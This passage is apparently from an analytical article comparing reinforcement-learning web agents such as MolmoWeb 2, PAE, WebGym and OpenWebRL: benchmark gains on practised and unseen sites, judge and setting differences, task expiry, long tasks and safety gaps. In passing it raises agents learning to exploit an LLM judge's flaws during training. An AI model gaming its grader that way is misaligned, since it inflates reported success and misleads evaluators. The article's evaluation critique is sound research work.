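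A bigger problem is that Ai2's technical report gives two sets of scores for the finished 27B model. The lower set, which yoon731 found in an appendix, is 63.0% on Online-Mind2Web and 34.5% on Odysseys. Both are below the main scores from before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.8% and 44.5%, which is below the finished 27B model's main scores on both tests but above its appendix scores.

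yoon731 suspects that the evaluation settings differed. If so, changing the settings moved the Online-Mind2Web score by 12.3 points, more than reinforcement learning did. The reported gain therefore means little unless Ai2 tested the model under the same settings before and after. Ai2 also ran each test only once. It averaged three verdicts from the judge, which reduces random variation in the grading but not in the agent's behaviour.

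### What changed since the first MolmoWeb

Ai2 released the first MolmoWeb in March 2026, in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The training data combined human and generated browsing attempts with questions about screenshots and exercises in locating items on a page (*MolmoWeb*, 2026). Training used no reinforcement learning. The 8B model scored 78.2% on WebVoyager and 35.3% on Online-Mind2Web, according to The Decoder's *AI2's fully open web agent MolmoWeb navigates the web using only screenshots*.

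MolmoWeb 2's 9B model scored 88.5% and 66.8% on the same test sets, but not all of the difference from the first MolmoWeb is due to reinforcement learning, because the underlying model, the demonstrations and the judge also changed. Before reinforcement learning, the larger 27B model had already reached 64.8% on Online-Mind2Web, 29.5 points above the first MolmoWeb. Reinforcement learning added another 10.5 points.

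Better demonstrations are a likely cause of the difference, since the newer underlying model does not explain it by itself. Qwen3.5-9B, from which Ai2 built the 9B agent, scored 29.9% on Online-Mind2Web without Ai2's training. But Ai2's figures for the 9B model don't separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of reinforcement learning.

### Gains on practised and unseen sites

The table compares scores before and after practice. For agents with a warm start, the "before" score is the score after the warm start. The gains are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals from Miller's formula.

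| Agent | Test sites | Tasks | Before and after | Gain | Test judge | Same judge in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebVoyager | Practised | 643 | 19.9% → 25.8% | 5.9 (1.3 to 10.5) | GPT-4o | Yes |
| OpenWebVoyager | Practised | 112 | 6.3% → 19.6% | 13.4 (4.8 to 22.0) | GPT-4o | Yes |
| OpenWebVoyager | Unseen | 106 | 6.6% → 10.4% | 3.8 (−3.7 to 11.3) | GPT-4o | Yes |
| PAE, 7B | Practised | 557 | 14.9% → 22.3% | 7.4 (2.9 to 11.9) | Claude 3 Sonnet | Yes |
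| PAE, 7B | Not practised | 500 | 9.1% → 16.3% | 7.2 (3.1 to 11.3) | Claude 3 Sonnet | Yes |
| PAE, 34B | Practised | 557 | 22.2% → 33.0% | 10.8 (5.6 to 16.0) | Claude 3 Sonnet | Yes |
| PAE, 34B | Not practised | 500 | 16.1% → 21.4% | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) | Claude 3 Sonnet | Yes |
| WebGym, 8B | Unseen | 1,167 | 26.2% → 42.9% | 16.7 (12.9 to 20.5) | GPT-4o | Yes |
| VeriEnv, Qwen3-4B | Unseen | 220 | 13.2% → 20.5% | 7.3 (0.3 to 14.2) | WebJudge, small version | No, code |
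| VeriEnv, Llama 3.2 3B | Unseen | 220 | 11.4% → 24.5% | 13.2 (6.1 to 20.2) | WebJudge, small version | No, code |
| OpenWebRL, 4B | Unclear | 300 | 47.0% → 67.0% | 20.0 (12.2 to 27.8) | o4-mini | No, GPT-4.1 |
| MolmoWeb 2, 27B | Unclear | 300 | 64.8% → 75.3% | 10.5 (3.2 to 17.8) | GPT-6 Luna | Yes |

Practice seems to help agents on unseen sites. WebGym provides the most precise estimate of this effect. VeriEnv's gains can't come from learning to exploit a judge's flaws, because code graded its practice attempts. PAE's sites are labelled "not practised" rather than unseen because its agents may have imitated Claude's attempts on them during the warm start.

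It is much less clear whether practice helps more on practised sites than on unseen ones. Only OpenWebVoyager and PAE tested both kinds of site. On the Mind2Web tasks, OpenWebVoyager's agent gained 9.6 points more on practised sites, but the interval for that difference runs from −1.8 to 21.0. PAE's 34B agent gained 5.5 points more on practised sites, with an interval from −1.6 to 12.6, and its 7B agent gained almost the same amount on both.

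These tests are too small to reliably compare gains on familiar and unseen sites. Suppose practice adds 10 points on familiar sites and 5 on unseen ones, and agents succeed on about 30% of tasks. Each group would need about 1,300 tasks for the 5-point difference between those gains to equal its margin of error.

The number of sites matters as well as the number of tasks, because tasks on one site tend to succeed or fail together. If each site has *m* tasks and the correlation between results on the same site is ρ, then *n* tasks are worth only about

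n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, OpenWebVoyager's 106 tasks on six sites are worth about 40, and PAE's 500 tasks on 85 sites about 336. WebGym's test loses nothing, since it has one task per site. Researchers who can afford only a few hundred test tasks should therefore spread them over as many sites as possible.

### Longer tasks

Odysseys separates agents more sharply than the older tests do. Local Model Watch gives these results for agents of similar size, all graded on the share of tasks completed perfectly:

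- Qwen3.5-9B, without Ai2's training: 3.7%
- OpenWebRL-8B: 9.8%
- Fara1.5-9B: 28.5%
- MolmoWeb 2, 9B: 38.5%

Errors accumulate over a long task, so a modest gain in reliability on each part can make a big difference. If a task has *k* independent parts and the agent completes each with probability *s*, it completes the whole task with probability sᵏ. Raising *s* from 60% to 80% increases the success rate by a third on a task with one part, but more than doubles it on a task with three.

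We can roughly check whether MolmoWeb 2's reinforcement learning carried over to longer tasks by treating each long task as a series of shorter ones that must all succeed. Before reinforcement learning, the 27B model scored 64.8% on Online-Mind2Web and 37.8% on Odysseys. An Odysseys task was therefore about as hard as 2.2 Online-Mind2Web tasks in a row, since 0.648 to the power 2.2 is about 0.38. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 75.3% on Online-Mind2Web. If the training had helped equally with every part of a long task, the model would score about 53% on Odysseys.

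The model reached 46.0%. Practice may therefore have helped less with skills that only long tasks need, such as remembering a price found on an earlier site. But the shortfall is about the size of the margin of error, and the two test sets use different tasks and perhaps different judges.

A shortfall on long tasks wouldn't be surprising, because the agent has fewer accepted attempts to learn from, and step limits can exclude the longest tasks altogether.

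### Imitation can carry over too

A gain on unseen sites doesn't show that an agent has to learn from its own attempts. Lù and Reddy claim in their April 2026 study of structured distillation that a student model can generalise after imitating a stronger model's attempts.

Imitation could teach general skills, as practice could. A student that copies how a stronger model applies filters on 50 different shops may learn to look for filters on any shop. If so, what the student learns would depend on the variety and quality of the attempts, not on who made them. MolmoWeb 2's high scores before reinforcement learning fit this explanation.

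Training on its own attempts should still help an agent with its own mistakes, which demonstrations from a competent model rarely cover. OpenWebRL's agent also came to outperform the model that provided its demonstrations, which would be hard to explain by imitation alone.

The two approaches need a direct comparison on unseen sites, with the same starting model, practice tasks and number of training examples. OpenWebVoyager's experiment on difficult sites came closest to this, but the results of its two versions differed by only two tasks on unseen sites.

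### Why scores from different years are hard to compare

If the tasks in a live-web test set kept expiring at the rate Xue and colleagues found for Mind2Web, half of them would be out of date after about 2.2 years.

Researchers drop outdated tasks or give them new dates, so two papers that report scores on the same test set may have used different tasks. WebVoyager began with 643 tasks, OpenWebRL used 595, and PAE left out Google Flights and Booking. WebVoyager was almost three years old when MolmoWeb 2 scored 94.2% on it. A score that high would hardly be possible unless Ai2 had removed or updated the outdated tasks, or the judge had accepted attempts at impossible ones.

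Dropping expired tasks may also unintentionally make a test easier. Travel and ticket tasks expire sooner than questions about a recipe or a programming library, and they involve more forms and date pickers.

Evaluations also use different judges. WebVoyager's judge gave Microsoft's Fara-7B a success rate about twice as high as the Universal Verifier did. Step limits range from 10 in PAE to 30 in most of OpenWebRL's tests. Some researchers pay for a browser service that gets past blocks, while others remove the sites that block their agents.

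The combined effect can be large. OpenWebRL's 8B agent averaged 68.7% across its developers' three tests, with 74.6% on WebVoyager and 65.3% on DeepShop, which implies about 66% on the third, Online-Mind2Web. When Ai2 tested the same agent on Online-Mind2Web, with GPT-6 Luna as the judge, it scored 28.3%. Fara1.5-9B's score fell less, from 63.4% in Microsoft's test to 50.9% in Ai2's. OpenWebRL's agent therefore leads by about three points in the developers' own tests but trails by more than 22 in Ai2's.

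A stricter judge may explain some of this. OpenWebRL's agent also depends on the messages about the effects of its actions and on the paid browser service. If Ai2's setup lacked either, the agent was tested under conditions it had not trained for. In that case, the 28.3% result may understate how well the training method works, but it may still indicate how the agent would perform for real users, who might also run it without those messages or that service.

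WebVoyager scores are also now too high to rank the best agents, though they can still show that an agent is poor. GLM-5.3 Flash, a competing model, scored 95.4%, 1.2 points above MolmoWeb 2's 27B model. With so few failures left, a difference this small could come from chance or from a few wrong verdicts.

The fairest way to compare the old and new agents is to run both in the same week, on the same tasks, with the same browser service and judge. Researchers should also save the trajectories so that a later judge can regrade old attempts by current standards, although regrading can't show how the old agent would perform on today's websites.

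### What the tests leave out

The most useful missing test would have people grade an agent on unseen sites before practice and after every round. Most scores in the table come from a single judge, and a final score doesn't show whether true success peaked earlier and then declined. The test needn't be very large. About 350 tasks per round would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 40%. Testing the starting agent and three rounds would take 1,400 human verdicts, or 2,800 with two graders per attempt.

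Purchases, logins and other consequential actions are a larger gap. According to Local Model Watch, Ai2 did not focus on logins or payments when training MolmoWeb 2, and it advises users not to give the agent passwords or payment details. Ai2 also recommends running the agent in an isolated browser, with a person watching who can stop it. The training covers only tasks given in one instruction, so the agent has had no practice handling user corrections partway through a task.

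Ai2 tested whether the agent refuses harmful requests. Adding 4,000 refusal examples to the training data raised the refusal rate from 61.9% to 95.5%, and Le Fil IA reports that the rate stayed at that level after reinforcement learning. This is reassuring, since training that rewards only completed tasks could have taught the agent to refuse less. But a refusal test doesn't measure whether an agent will carry out a legitimate request safely, for example by buying the right ticket only once.

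Success rates don't show this risk because they count every failure as 0. Suppose an agent orders the right product in 75% of attempts, the wrong one in 10%, and nothing in 15%. If the harm from a wrong order is ten times the benefit of a right one, the agent does more harm than good. An agent that orders correctly in 60% of attempts and stops to ask the user in the rest would be worth using, but would rank lower on every test in the table.

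Researchers could measure this on copies of shopping websites, where code can check the order and no real money is spent. They would need to count wrong orders separately from unfinished ones and include tasks where the agent should stop and ask the user.
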